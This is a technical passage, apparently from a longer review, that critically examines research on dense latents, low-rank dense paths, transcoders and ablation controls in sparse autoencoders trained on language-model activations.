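$$w_i^\top x = w_i^\top \mu + w_i^\top (x - \mu)$$

If one coordinate is always about 1,000 and the others vary by about 1, a latent with a weight of 0.01 on that coordinate receives +10 on every token and always fires. With a weight of −0.01 it receives −10 and never does. From this, Simon and colleagues derive the share of latents whose input is negative on every one of $N$ tokens:

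$$P(\text{dead}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $C$ is about 4.26 for 100,000 tokens. The formula predicts that about 0.001% of latents are dead for $\gamma = 1$ and 30% for $\gamma = 8$, approaching 50% as $\gamma$ grows. In a TopK SAE, additional latents are dead because they never rank among the $k$ strongest.

They tested the prediction on 454 model-layer combinations, covering language, images, proteins and genomes. The rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the initial share of dead latents was 0.82 for latents with permanently negative inputs and 0.89 for those that lose the competition. Subtracting the mean activation, or initializing the SAE's bias to it, removes the constant part. This mean-centring lowered the share of latents that were dead before training from 83% to nearly zero in the protein model ESM3, and from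 98% to under 5% in AlphaFold3.

Evo1, a genomic model, was the exception. Four of its 4,096 principal components hold 99% of the variance. Even with mean-centring, 73% of its latents were dead at the start, because only latents aligned with those few components could rank among the strongest. Rescaling all components to equal variance removed the problem.

Language models were barely affected. Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tried, and $\gamma$ was below 1 in GPT-2. Constant offsets are therefore unlikely to cause many of the dense latents in language models, although at high $\gamma$ they would produce latents that fire on every token even if the data had no dense variation.

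However, massive activations can create such an offset even when the SAE's inputs are mean-centred. In the example where one token in a hundred is extreme, the mean along the extreme direction is 30, so centring shifts every ordinary token to −30. For Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan's figures imply an offset of about −280. The SAE's bias could absorb this in principle, but with their learning rate and 20,000 training steps, each coordinate of the bias can move by only about 6, so latents probably have to represent the rest on every ordinary token.

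This would explain why an average of 27 of the 64 latents active on ordinary tokens in Qwen-2.5-7B are partly aligned with PC1. Some of these latents may be dense only because a few extreme tokens have shifted the mean. Simon and colleagues start the bias at the geometric median rather than the mean, because rare extreme tokens hardly affect this kind of average. Training the same SAE from that starting point would show whether those latents are still active on ordinary tokens.

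## What changes when a dense path is added beside the sparse dictionary?

The PC1 bypass carries a single direction, which researchers fix before training. Deng and colleagues tested their hypothesis with a wider dense path, a linear bottleneck of rank $r$ that learns its own directions. It runs in parallel with an SAE, and the reconstruction is the sum of the two paths:

$$\hat{x} = \underbrace{BAx}_{\text{dense path}} + \underbrace{W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}}_{\text{sparse dictionary}}$$

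The matrix $A$ reduces the activation to $r$ signed numbers, and $B$ maps them back to a full-size vector. $Ax$ estimates the hypothesis's $z$, and $B$ estimates its $U$. The dense path has no threshold or sparsity penalty, so all $r$ numbers can vary on every token.

Deng and colleagues added the dense path to BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In this model, a rank-24 path has about 110,000 weights, while an SAE with 16,384 latents has about 75 million. The rank-24 path reduced the number of dense latents by up to 84%. At matched sparsity, both types of SAE also improved on two measures of dictionary quality, sparse probing and targeted probe perturbation, though the abstract gives no figures.

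The hypothesis predicts the drop in dense latents. In the earlier example of 24 Gaussian coordinates, a rank-24 path would represent all of them and free 48 latents for other features.

The drop in dense latents also bears on whether most of them lie in principal components 6 to 24, which Sun and colleagues' taxonomy left open. Deng and colleagues' path nearly coincides with the top 24 components, so many dense latents at layer 12 may lie largely in those components. Alternatively, some latents may have dropped just below the threshold. A latent that goes from firing on 11% of tokens to 9% no longer counts as dense, although it has barely changed.

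Matched sparsity normally means an equal L0, which does not count the numbers in the dense path. An SAE with an L0 of 40 and a rank-24 path describes each token with 64 numbers. Each of the path's numbers takes somewhat fewer bits to store than an active latent, because a sparse code must also record which latents are active, which takes 14 bits per active latent in a dictionary of 16,384. Comparing the combined model with an ordinary SAE at L0 values between 40 and 64 would show how much of the improvement comes from the extra numbers.

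### The two measures of dictionary quality

Both measures belong to SAEBench, a widely used set of SAE evaluations. Sparse probing tests whether a few latents are enough to recognise a known concept, such as positive sentiment or a news topic:

1. Collect texts with the concept and texts without it.
2. Compute each latent's average strength on the two groups, and keep the $k$ latents with the largest difference. Often $k$ is 1.
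3. Train a linear classifier on those $k$ strengths alone and measure its accuracy on new texts. With equal groups, guessing scores 0.5.

Targeted probe perturbation tests whether one can remove a concept without disturbing others:

1. Train a linear classifier, or probe, on the model's activations for each of several classes, such as the professions in a set of biographies.
2. For each class $i$, find the latents that contribute most to its probe's decisions.
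3. Remove those latents and record $D_{ij}$, the loss of accuracy in the probe for class $j$.
4. Subtract the average loss in the other probes from the average loss in the matching ones:

$$\mathrm{TPP} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i}\, D_{ii} - \operatorname*{mean}_{i \neq j}\, D_{ij}$$

If removing the latents for any one class, such as "nurse", lowers the matching probe's accuracy by 20 points and every other probe's by 3 points, the score is 0.17.

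A dense path can raise this second score by moving shared content out of the latents. Suppose the directions for several professions share a component $m$, as in the earlier example of 1,000 features. In an ordinary SAE, removing the latent for one profession also changes the activation along $m$, which can disturb the other probes. If the dense path carries $m$, the latents no longer need to include it, and removing one leaves $m$ intact. The latents are then better isolated from each other, but only because the test no longer changes the component they shared.

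Sparse probing avoids this problem because its classifier takes only the latents as input. The classifier cannot use any concept that moves into the dense path, so a higher score must come from the latents.

### Frozen dictionaries score nearly as well

It is less clear that a high sparse probing score means an SAE has found the model's features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared trained SAEs with versions that had some weights fixed or restricted. They mainly used SAEs with 73,728 latents, trained on 500 million tokens at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the same layer Deng and colleagues used. One baseline froze the decoder directions at their random starting values, and another froze the encoder in the same way. In a third, the soft-frozen decoder, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its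 starting value.

The baselines scored 0.69 on sparse probing, compared with 0.72 for trained SAEs. For BatchTopK at an L0 of 225, a fully frozen decoder matched the trained SAE's 0.70, and a frozen encoder reached 0.65. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the baselines' performance partly to dictionary size, since among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

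The soft-frozen baseline is only partly random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point has 36% of its squared length free to move, so it could reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a real feature. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The fully frozen decoder is therefore the stricter test, and its score is stronger evidence against sparse probing as a measure.

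An improvement in sparse probing shows that some latents track the tested concepts better, but it's weak evidence that the dictionary as a whole is closer to the model's features. Adding the rank-24 path to an SAE with a frozen decoder would help interpret Deng and colleagues' result. If the frozen SAE improved just as much, the improvement would come from the latents no longer having to reconstruct the leading components, and better learned directions would not be needed to explain it.

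Korznikov and colleagues used a different intervention test from targeted probe perturbation. It transfers latent strengths between tokens, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris", and checks whether the model's output then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. BatchTopK SAEs with fully frozen decoders scored 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for trained ones, although the soft-frozen version scored as high as the trained SAE or higher. Tests that intervene on latents may therefore be harder to pass with random directions, which would make the improvement in targeted probe perturbation the more informative of the two improvements.

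*ReSAE* (2026) removes part of the activation before sparse coding, so that the latents describe what the model does at a layer and not what it merely passes on. On seven layers of Gemma 2 9B, sparse probing accuracy rose from 0.786 to 0.840 with one latent and from 0.865 to 0.901 with five. Targeted probe perturbation hardly changed under one way of allocating the removed latents (0.121 before, 0.118 after) and improved clearly under another. The new dictionaries also had fewer near-duplicate directions but explained less of the original variance. Probing scores can therefore improve without removing a low-rank component, so better scores alone do not support the low-rank hypothesis.

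### Why the path finds the top principal components

A linear path trained on squared error would find the top principal components, as Deng and colleagues' path did, in almost any data. Consider the path without an SAE, and let the columns $u_i$ of $U$ be perpendicular unit vectors. If the activations have mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the error is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - UU^\top x\rVert^2 = \operatorname{tr}\Sigma - \sum_{i=1}^{r} u_i^\top \Sigma\, u_i$$

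The first term is the total variance, and the second is the variance along the chosen directions. The error is smallest when the path covers the top $r$ principal components. It depends on the data only through $\Sigma$, so sparse data and Gaussian noise with the same covariance give the same path. Massive activations can also shift the path toward their own directions, because they can add a lot of variance to $\Sigma$.

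Training the path together with an SAE somewhat changes which directions are best assigned to the path. In the earlier example, the direction with a value of 1,000 on one token in 1,000 has ten times the variance of the Gaussian direction with a standard deviation of 10, but a single rarely active latent can represent it. The Gaussian direction would occupy a latent on most tokens. An ideal combined model with a rank-one path would therefore use the path for the Gaussian direction and the dictionary for the rare one, whereas principal component analysis would assign the rare one to the path.

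Deng and colleagues' dense path matches the components that variance alone would select. Those components may still be dense, but the match doesn't show that the path selects for density. A path that left out high-variance sparse directions would be good evidence of that.

### The missing control on sparse data

The direct check is to train the same bottleneck on artificial data that contains only sparse features. The bottleneck could reduce error even there. In the earlier example of 1,000 sparse features $g_j = 0.5\,m + 0.866\,h_j$, with PC1 along $m$, an SAE with five active latents per token, including a dense one along $m$, had an average squared error of about 4.5. If a rank-one path carries $m$ instead, all five latents can represent the $h_j$, and the error drops to about 3.8.

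This toy model reproduces several of Deng and colleagues' findings, even though no feature in its data is dense. The dense latent disappears, the dense path coincides with PC1, and reconstruction improves at the same L0. An ordinary SAE with six active latents could also reach an error of 3.8, so the path improves reconstruction by as much as one extra active latent would.

A larger control could start from Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic data, which combines 3,200 features with random directions in 100 dimensions. About 20 features are active at a time. In the more realistic of two versions, firing rates range from a few in a million to 6%, so no feature is dense. However, independent features with random directions spread their variance too evenly. By a standard random-matrix estimate, the largest principal component has only about twice the variance of the average component, so a low-rank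 path would have little to capture.

A fair control needs features that share directions, so that the covariance resembles that of real activations. One could build two datasets with the same covariance, one with 24 shared directions that arise only from sparse features and the other with 24 independent Gaussian coordinates. If the bottleneck affected both datasets in the same way, its effects would not distinguish a dense component from overlapping sparse features. The distribution of the path's values would probably not distinguish them either, because a sum over many active features is close to Gaussian.

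The true features would also be known, so the control could test whether the dense path improves the dictionary. On the data with varied firing rates, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs left much room for improvement. They explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mainly the most frequent ones. TopK recovered 43%. The test would need a strict recovery criterion, because a latent along $h_j$ has a cosine similarity of 0.87 with $g_j$ despite containing none of the shared part.

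### Skip transcoders

A dense path has a clearer purpose in a transcoder, which predicts an MLP layer's output from its input. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, added a linear skip connection to a TopK transcoder:

$$\hat{y} = W_2\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\mathrm{skip}}\,x + b_2$$

Here $x$ is the layer's input, $\hat{y}$ is the predicted output, and $W_{\mathrm{skip}}$ is a full matrix with no limit on its rank. Such a path would not work in an SAE, whose target is its own input, because the path could copy the activation and leave the latents nothing to reconstruct. In a transcoder, the path can reproduce only the linear part of the MLP's computation.

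Paulo and colleagues replaced the MLP's output with each method's output and measured how much the model's cross-entropy rose. The SAEs in this comparison reconstruct MLP outputs.

| Model | Active latents | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 0.49% | – | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 1.50% | – | 1.00% |
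| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 1.60% | – | 0.53% |

Skip transcoders did best in every row. Their largest gain over an SAE, in Gemma 2 2B, reflects both the dense path and the change to predicting from the MLP's input. Only the Pythia-160M rows separate these effects, and there the skip connection cut the harm by 41% and 60%. The 60% figure may be too high, because the plain transcoder did worse with 64 active latents than with 32, which suggests a poor training run.

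The skip connection did not make the latents harder to interpret. In one test, a language model tried to identify which texts activate a latent, given a written explanation of that latent. For Pythia-160M with 32 active latents, its accuracy was 78.7% for plain transcoders and 80.9% for skip transcoders. Sparse probing scores were similar for skip transcoders and SAEs.

The firing rates are more relevant to the low-rank hypothesis. Paulo and colleagues found no significant difference in firing-rate distributions between SAEs and skip transcoders, although the skip connection can carry any amount of dense linear content. Their result therefore shows no obvious equivalent of the large drop in dense latents that Deng and colleagues found in the residual stream. This may be because many frequent latents in MLP layers represent nonlinear functions of the input, which a linear path cannot compute.

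Paulo and colleagues did not analyse what the skip connection carries, but suggested starting with a singular value decomposition. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025), which replaced parts of Pythia-160M with written explanations, used the same type of connection and also left analysing it for later. A skip transcoder's latents can therefore be easy to interpret while an unknown share of the MLP's computation goes through a matrix that nobody has explained.

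*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) includes transcoders with and without skip connections for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Skip connections improved reconstruction at a given L0. They also reduced the number of latents needed to account for a given share of the total influence when tracing how the model arrives at a particular token. However, part of that influence can pass through the linear skip connection, so a smaller graph of latents is not necessarily a more complete explanation.

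The SAEs in this release have no dense path, but McDougall and colleagues still eliminated every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens by using an aggressive version of the frequency penalty. A drop like the one Deng and colleagues found can therefore occur without a dense path.

### Signed codes

Another approach keeps a single sparse dictionary but lets latent strengths be negative. *AbsTopK* (2025) selects the $k$ strengths with the largest absolute values and keeps their signs. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* uses learned thresholds on both sides of zero, so the number of active latents can vary between tokens.

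Signed codes, which allow negative strengths, remove the duplication in antipodal pairs but leave the latents dense. To reconstruct 24 Gaussian coordinates exactly, a signed SAE needs 24 latents instead of 48, but each fires on nearly every token instead of half of them. The number of dense latents would therefore fall by 50%, while the average number active would stay at 24. Sun and colleagues found that antipodal pairs disappeared when they allowed negative strengths, which confirms that the pairs result from the constraint on signs.

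The evidence on the quality of signed codes is mixed. *AbsTopK* reports better results for them than for TopK and JumpReLU on four language models, across seven probing and steering tasks and three other measures. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that signed codes reconstructed activations worse than TopK in both Pythia-160M and the vision model DINOv2. It suggests that differences in training may explain the conflict. One advantage of signed codes over a dense path is that everything they represent stays in the dictionary, where researchers can examine it latent by latent.

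### Separating what the context predicts

A dense path can also have a criterion other than variance for what belongs in it. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, propose Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each activation $x_t$ into a part that earlier tokens predict and a part that is new:

$$x_t = p_t + n_t, \qquad p_t \perp n_t$$

A learned attention mechanism computes $p_t$ from the preceding activations, and a sparse code describes $n_t$. Lubana and colleagues argue that ordinary SAEs are poorly suited to text because their loss is a sum over separate tokens, which amounts to assuming that the latents on one token are independent of those on the next.

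Lubana and colleagues found that in two language models, the activations of the previous 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in the current one. Some overlap is inevitable, because in a model with 2,304 dimensions, a random vector would have about 22% of its squared length in the subspace spanned by 500 others. The activations also had more intrinsic dimensions later in a text, although a TopK SAE allows the same number of active latents at every token. They prove that when this number is too small for the local geometry, even neighbouring points must activate different sets of latents.

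They report that the predictable part tracks events in a story and turns in a conversation, and that it reflects the correct parse of garden-path sentences, whose openings suggest a wrong reading. Language models could also explain the latents for the new part, much as they do for an ordinary SAE. The criterion gives the dense path a definite role, which a path trained only to reduce squared error lacks.

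However, predictability is different from density across a whole corpus. A feature for casinos might be active throughout one text in a thousand, so an SAE latent for it would fire on only 0.1% of tokens, yet within that text it would be easy to predict from context. Whether the current token is a noun matters on every token but is often new information. The predictable part can also lie in different directions in different texts, so it need not have low rank overall. Of the dense latents that Sun and colleagues described, those that track the current topic best match the predictable part, while those for word class would probably belong at least partly to the new part.

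## Does the model need the dense component?

A dense path can capture much of an activation's variance without capturing anything the model uses, so Deng and colleagues removed the component that their rank-24 path learned at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and compared the effect with those of other removals. They measured next-token cross-entropy and the accuracy of topic classification on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from 57 subjects.

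| Removed | Cross-entropy, relative to the intact model | Topic classification |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 98.7% |
| Learned rank-24 component | 7.5 | Chance |
| Top 24 principal components | 2.8 | – |
| 787 latents most aligned with the component | 2.9 | – |
| 2,048 latents aligned with topic | – | Virtually unchanged |

They conclude that the component is "causally necessary" and call it a computational scaffold. But it could be necessary for either of two reasons. The model may use information in the component that varies from token to token, as the low-rank hypothesis assumes. Or the model may only need activations along these directions to stay near their usual values, much as GPT-2 needs the extreme value at the first token. In that case, removing the component would harm the model's performance even if the component carried no information about the text.

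### Worse than guessing

A model that gives every token the same probability has a cross-entropy equal to the logarithm of its vocabulary size. For Gemma's vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, that is ln 256,000, or about 12.45 nats. If the intact model's loss is above 12.45/7.5 = 1.66 nats, a 7.5-fold rise makes the model worse than uniform guessing.

Deng and colleagues' abstract gives the ratios but not the baseline loss, which two other measurements put near 3 nats. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, a page of test results for a Gemma Scope SAE at the same layer, lists 2.94 nats for the intact model. Delisle and Tan measured 3.00 on Wikipedia text. The model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 5% at a loss of 2.94 and 19% at a loss of 1.66, so a baseline below 1.66 would require unusually predictable text.

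Removing the learned component would raise the loss from a baseline of 2.94 nats to about 22, and removing the top 24 principal components would raise it to about 8.2. At a loss of 22 nats, the correct token typically gets about 1/15,000 of the probability that uniform guessing would give it.

Neuronpedia also lists the loss with the whole layer ablated, which is 12.44 nats. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) describes this kind of ablation, for the same model and layer, as replacing the entire residual stream with the zero vector. Removing 24 of the 2,304 dimensions would therefore raise the loss more than removing all of them.

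Lost information alone cannot explain such a result. A predictor that knows nothing about the context can still use the overall frequencies of tokens, which gives a lower loss than the 12.45 nats of uniform guessing. A loss above 12.45 therefore means that the later layers turn the altered activation into confident wrong predictions. With a baseline of 2.94, lost information could account for at most 9.5 nats of the 19.1-nat rise in loss, so at least half of the rise would come from broken computation. The 8.2-nat rise for the principal components is below this bound, so it could come from lost information alone, though broken computation may also contribute.

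### Replacing a component with its usual value

The choice between mean ablation and zero ablation could matter a lot at layer 12, where the mean activation is far from zero. Neuronpedia lists an average activation length of 149, a squared error of 1.54 per coordinate, and 75% of the variance explained. The total squared error is 1.54 × 2,304, or about 3,550. This is the unexplained quarter of the variance, so the full variance is about 14,200. Subtracting that from 149², or about 22,200, leaves roughly the squared length of the mean activation, 8,000, so the mean has a length of about 90. If the ablated directions contain most of this offset, zeroing them would shift every activation by up to 90, while mean ablation would leave the offset in place.

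Delisle and Tan compared such replacements for single directions in the middle layer of several models. The table gives the change in cross-entropy, in nats, relative to the intact model.

| Model | PC1 at its overall mean | PC1 at its mean for the position | PC2 removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | +0.41 | +0.30 | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +2.01 | 0.00 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
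| Qwen-2.5-7B | +5.87 | +1.86 | 0.00 | +0.01 |
| Gemma-2-2B | +0.18 | 0.00 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.33 | 0.00 | −0.09 | 0.00 |

In Gemma 2 2B, fixing PC1 at its overall mean raised the loss by only 6%, and using its mean at each position in the passage instead eliminated 98% of that rise. The model evidently needs PC1's unusual value at the start of a text but little of its other variation. Removing PC2 even lowered the loss slightly.

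These measurements come from layer 13. Deng and colleagues studied an adjacent layer, where removing 24 components raised the loss 2.8-fold. Most of that rise must therefore come from something other than the information in PC1. It could come from the other 23 components, an interaction between several of them, or setting the components to zero rather than to their means.

In another experiment, Delisle and Tan deleted the PC1 part of a single MLP layer's output and, in some runs, restored the original PC1 value at the middle layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, deleting it from the second layer's MLP raised the loss from 2.60 to 10.91, close to the 11.8 nats expected from guessing uniformly over Llama's vocabulary. Restoring PC1 about fourteen layers later only reduced the loss to 10.82. This suggests that the deletion had already disrupted computation in the layers in between, and that the harm was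 not simply due to the final layers lacking the PC1 value. In Pythia-6.9B, by contrast, restoring the value after a similar deletion undid about three-quarters of the harm.

### Why two nearly identical subspaces might differ

The learned component nearly coincides with the top 24 principal components, yet removing it raised the loss by almost 14 nats more than removing them did, against a baseline loss of 2.94 nats. Several explanations are possible, but no direct evidence supports any of them.

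One possibility is that they subtracted the output of the dense path, $BAx$, which need not be an orthogonal projection. Suppose that the path has rank one, that $B$ is the direction (1, 0), and that $A$ adds the two coordinates of the activation. Then

$$x - BAx = (x_1, x_2) - (x_1 + x_2,\ 0) = (-x_2,\ x_2)$$

The path writes exactly along the first axis, so if PC1 is that axis, comparing their directions would show no difference. But subtracting the path's output replaces the first coordinate with the negative of the second, instead of setting it to zero.

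The path can overshoot along some direction as long as the SAE's latents subtract the excess. Training does little to prevent this, because the loss depends only on the sum of the two outputs. When this happens, removing only the path's output would leave an activation unlike any the model normally produces.

If they instead projected the learned subspace out, a slight misalignment could still matter. Take an activation of 3,000 along the first axis, about the size of the extreme values along PC1 in GPT-2, and remove a direction that is 2 degrees off:

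$$(3000,\ 0) \;\to\; (3.7,\ -104.6)$$

The removal clears the first coordinate but changes the second from zero to about 105, compared with an average activation length of 149 at layer 12. If all 24 directions were off by 2 degrees, the average squared cosine between the two subspaces would still be 0.999. On an ordinary token with 75 along the first axis, the same error would add only 2.6 to the second coordinate, so most of the distortion would occur on the few tokens with massive activations. Many of these tokens are attention sinks, so an error there can affect the rest of the text.

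The explanation most favourable to Deng and colleagues is that the learned component includes a direction that matters to the model but has too little variance to be among the top 24 components. If 23 directions matched exactly and one not at all, the average squared cosine would be 0.96. However, they trained the path to reconstruct activations, not to preserve the model's predictions, so it would include such a direction only by chance or because the SAE represented it badly.

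A simple test for misalignment would be to tilt the top 24 principal components by a few degrees in random directions and remove the tilted subspace. If the rise in loss went from 2.8-fold to about 7.5-fold, misalignment would explain the gap. Removing both subspaces by orthogonal projection would show whether the gap comes from the method of removal.

### Interventions that activate unused directions

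The small error in the misalignment example is a case of a more general problem. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that intervening on a subspace can change a model's behaviour through a normally dormant pathway. The paper studied activation patching, which replaces part of one activation with the corresponding part of another.

Consider two kinds of text, with activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The first coordinate distinguishes them, but no later layer reads it. The second coordinate is always zero on normal text, although a later layer would respond strongly if it changed. Now patch along the diagonal direction (1, 1), moving that part of the first activation into the second:

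$$(-1,\ 0) \;\to\; (0,\ 1)$$

The output changes because the second coordinate is now 1. The two kinds of text differ only in the first coordinate, which doesn't affect the output, but a researcher could conclude from this change that the model distinguishes them along the diagonal. Removing the diagonal direction causes the same problem because it also changes the second coordinate, turning (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5).

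Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that this definition of an illusion is too broad and also counts intuitive and desirable explanations. Almost any direction has some part that the later layers ignore, so finding such a part does not discredit the direction. They also attributed the illusions observed in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces.

The dispute mainly concerns methods that search for the subspace with the greatest effect on the output, because such a search can favour dormant directions. Deng and colleagues' path did not come from such a search, but the arithmetic still applies to it. A very large component can move the activation far outside its normal range along a dormant direction, even if the component is almost perpendicular to that direction. The reply's objection is about how to interpret a subspace, so it does not remove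 this concern.

### A baseline that resembles real activations

A large effect from removing a component is easier to interpret when compared with the effect of a different change of the same size, but the choice of comparison can reverse the conclusion. Gurnee (2024) found that replacing activations with SAE reconstructions harmed predictions more than random changes of the same length did, and called the SAE errors pathological. Engels and colleagues recount that Heimersheim and Mendel, and later Lee and Heimersheim, instead used changes in the direction of the difference between two randomly chosen activations. Compared with these changes, the SAE errors no longer looked unusually harmful.

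A likely reason is that random changes mostly miss the directions along which activations vary. In 2,304 dimensions, any 24 directions account for about 1% of a random vector's squared length. If the leading 24 components carry 40% of the variance, they account on average for 40% of the squared length of the difference between two activations. The random baseline therefore changes activations very little along the directions to which the model is probably most sensitive.

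Comparing the learned component with 24 random directions would be an even weaker test, because those directions would carry only about 1% of the variance. It takes about 920 random directions to remove 40% of the variance. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) used controls that match the size of the distortion. It kept the leading quarter or half of the activations' token-space dimensions and compared this truncation with random subspaces and Gaussian noise. Keeping a quarter lowered accuracy by 7.17 percentage points. But truncation did more harm than every control in only two of twelve combinations of model, dataset and rank, so the drop alone is not strong evidence for a special set of directions.

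A rough comparison suggests that direction matters at layer 12. The SAE on Neuronpedia's page leaves an error with a norm of about 60 but raises cross-entropy by only 0.11 nats, from 2.94 to 3.05. If the dense component carries 40% of the variance, its typical deviation from the mean is about 75, which is not much larger. A 2.8-fold or 7.5-fold rise is therefore hard to explain by the amount of variance removed. A few extreme tokens or a large constant offset could still explain the rise, because either could make the actual change much larger than 75.

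### Hundreds of latents against one component

Deng and colleagues interpret the weaker effect of removing latents as a sign that the sparse dictionary encodes the component redundantly. This is plausible, but data with no dense features could give the same result. In the earlier example of 1,000 sparse features that share a direction $m$, the average activation along $m$ is 5. Removing 100 of the latents lowers this average only to 4.5, because the other 900 still contribute, while removing the direction $m$ lowers it to 0.

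The 2.9-fold rise from removing 787 latents is also hard to compare with the other figures. Each latent may lie partly outside the component, so removing it may delete other content too. Removing latents can also break cancellations between them, which made GPT-2's importance rankings unstable. The 2.9-fold figure could therefore overestimate or underestimate what the component contributes through the dictionary.

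The topic result raises a similar question, because topic information can be spread across many latents without being dense. A text about medicine activates latents for bones, drugs, hospitals and many other things, and a classifier can add up this evidence. Removing 2,048 latents chosen for their alignment with topic may leave enough weak evidence in the others for the classifier to identify the topic.

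The meaning of the fall in accuracy from 98.7% to chance depends on whether the classifier was retrained after the removal. A linear classifier trained on intact activations tends to rely on directions with high variance. If one direction separates two topics by ten times as much as another, it gives the same separation with a tenth of the weight, and training methods usually favour small weights. The classifier may therefore place nearly all its weight on the 24 removed directions. Without retraining, it would then give every text almost the same scores and the same predicted topic, so accuracy would drop to chance even if the remaining 2,280 dimensions could still be used to identify the topic.

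The result would be much stronger if a newly trained classifier also performed at chance, because it would mean that no linear classifier could find the topic outside the component. But latents for words such as "femur" must still leave some trace there, unless they too lie almost entirely in the 24 directions. A fixed classifier seems the more likely explanation, though a newly trained one is also possible.

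### Controls that separate use from damage

The most direct control keeps the component realistic but makes its information wrong. Let $x'$ be the activation from another text at the same position. One then replaces

$$x \;\to\; x - UU^\top(x - x')$$

All 24 replacement coordinates come from a single real activation, so they have normal sizes and occur in a normal combination. If the loss stayed close to 3 nats, the model would need typical values in these directions but would make little use of what they encode. If the loss rose several-fold, the model would depend more on that information, but some of the increase could come from a misleading signal in the replacement. For instance, the replacement could combine the words of a medical text with a signal for sport, which may never happen naturally. Mean ablation avoids the misleading signal but produces a less typical vector, so the two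 ablations are more informative together than either is alone.

The results of resampling can depend on which tokens are resampled. When Delisle and Tan ranked GPT-2's latents by replacing their strengths with random draws on every token, only 4% of the top 50 recurred in another training run. When they drew new nonzero strengths only on the tokens where a latent normally fires, 83% recurred. The first method activates latents on tokens where they are usually inactive, so it adds a new disturbance while removing the old signal.

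Removing the component also changes normalisation, which needs a separate control. If the component has 40% of an activation's squared length, removing it makes RMSNorm scale up everything else by 29%. On a token with 3,000 along the component and 100 in all other directions, the rest grows about thirtyfold. To prevent this, one can record every normalisation scale from an intact run, both in the thirteen layers after layer 12 and before the unembedding matrix, and reuse those scales after the removal. Any remaining harm would come from the missing component and its effects on later layers. However, reusing the scales also distorts the computation, because later layers would receive shorter vectors than usual.

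One can also test the component by keeping it and removing the rest:

$$x \;\to\; \bar{x} + UU^\top(x - \bar{x})$$

This test would show how well the component alone supports the model's predictions. A low score would not mean the component is unimportant, since a signal can be useful only in combination with others. The test is easier to interpret for topics, because one can train a new classifier on the 24 coordinates without running the later layers. Its accuracy should be compared with that of a classifier trained on 24 random projections of the same activations, which may also do well because exam topics are easy to recognise.

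The harm from removing a direction can be a poor guide to how much information it carries. In Gemma 2 2B, Delisle and Tan used regressions to predict the entropy of the model's output from different parts of the activation. PC1 alone explained 2% of the variance in entropy, the activation without PC1 explained 68%, and the whole activation explained 70%. For token frequency, PC1 explained 0.5% and the rest explained 94%. Yet fixing PC1 at its mean raised the loss by 0.18 nats, more than removing a random direction or PC2 did.

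## Is the dense component the part that sparse dictionaries fail to reconstruct?

An SAE can represent part of an activation poorly in two ways. It can reconstruct that part using many latents, or using latents that fire on much of the text, which makes the dictionary hard to interpret. It can also leave that part out of the reconstruction, in which case the part ends up in the error. Dense latents are evidence of the first problem, because a latent contributes to the reconstruction whenever it fires. Whether the dense component is also missing from the reconstruction depends on what the error contains.

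### The constant term in scaling fits

Gao and colleagues fitted the error of their GPT-4 SAEs as a function of the number of latents $n$ and the number active on each token, $k$:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k\,\ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}$$

$L$ is the fraction of variance unexplained. Only the first term depends on the number of latents, $n$, and it shrinks as $n$ grows. The second term is therefore the error that would remain with unlimited latents if the fit held that far. With 16 million latents and 128 active, the formula gives an error of 23%, of which the second term makes up 18 percentage points.

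They had not expected a constant term. They raise the possibility that activations contain other kinds of structure, in the extreme case unstructured noise, which an SAE would learn extremely slowly. By a rough calculation, this is because the best match among a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions captures only about 0.6% of a Gaussian vector's squared length, and the best among 16 million captures about 0.7%.

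Noise of this kind fills thousands of directions, unlike a low-rank component. The constant in the fit also probably comes from many directions, because raising $k$ from 32 to 128 lowers it only from 20% to 18%. If a component with 24 Gaussian coordinates caused most of the constant, the drop should have been larger, since 128 active latents could easily represent that component.

The size of the constant is uncertain. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) fitted a similar formula to TopK SAEs and found a constant of about 8% at 32 active latents, but its dictionaries differed in width by only a factor of four. The constant is also not a strict limit. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct everything with one active latent by having a direction for every possible activation.

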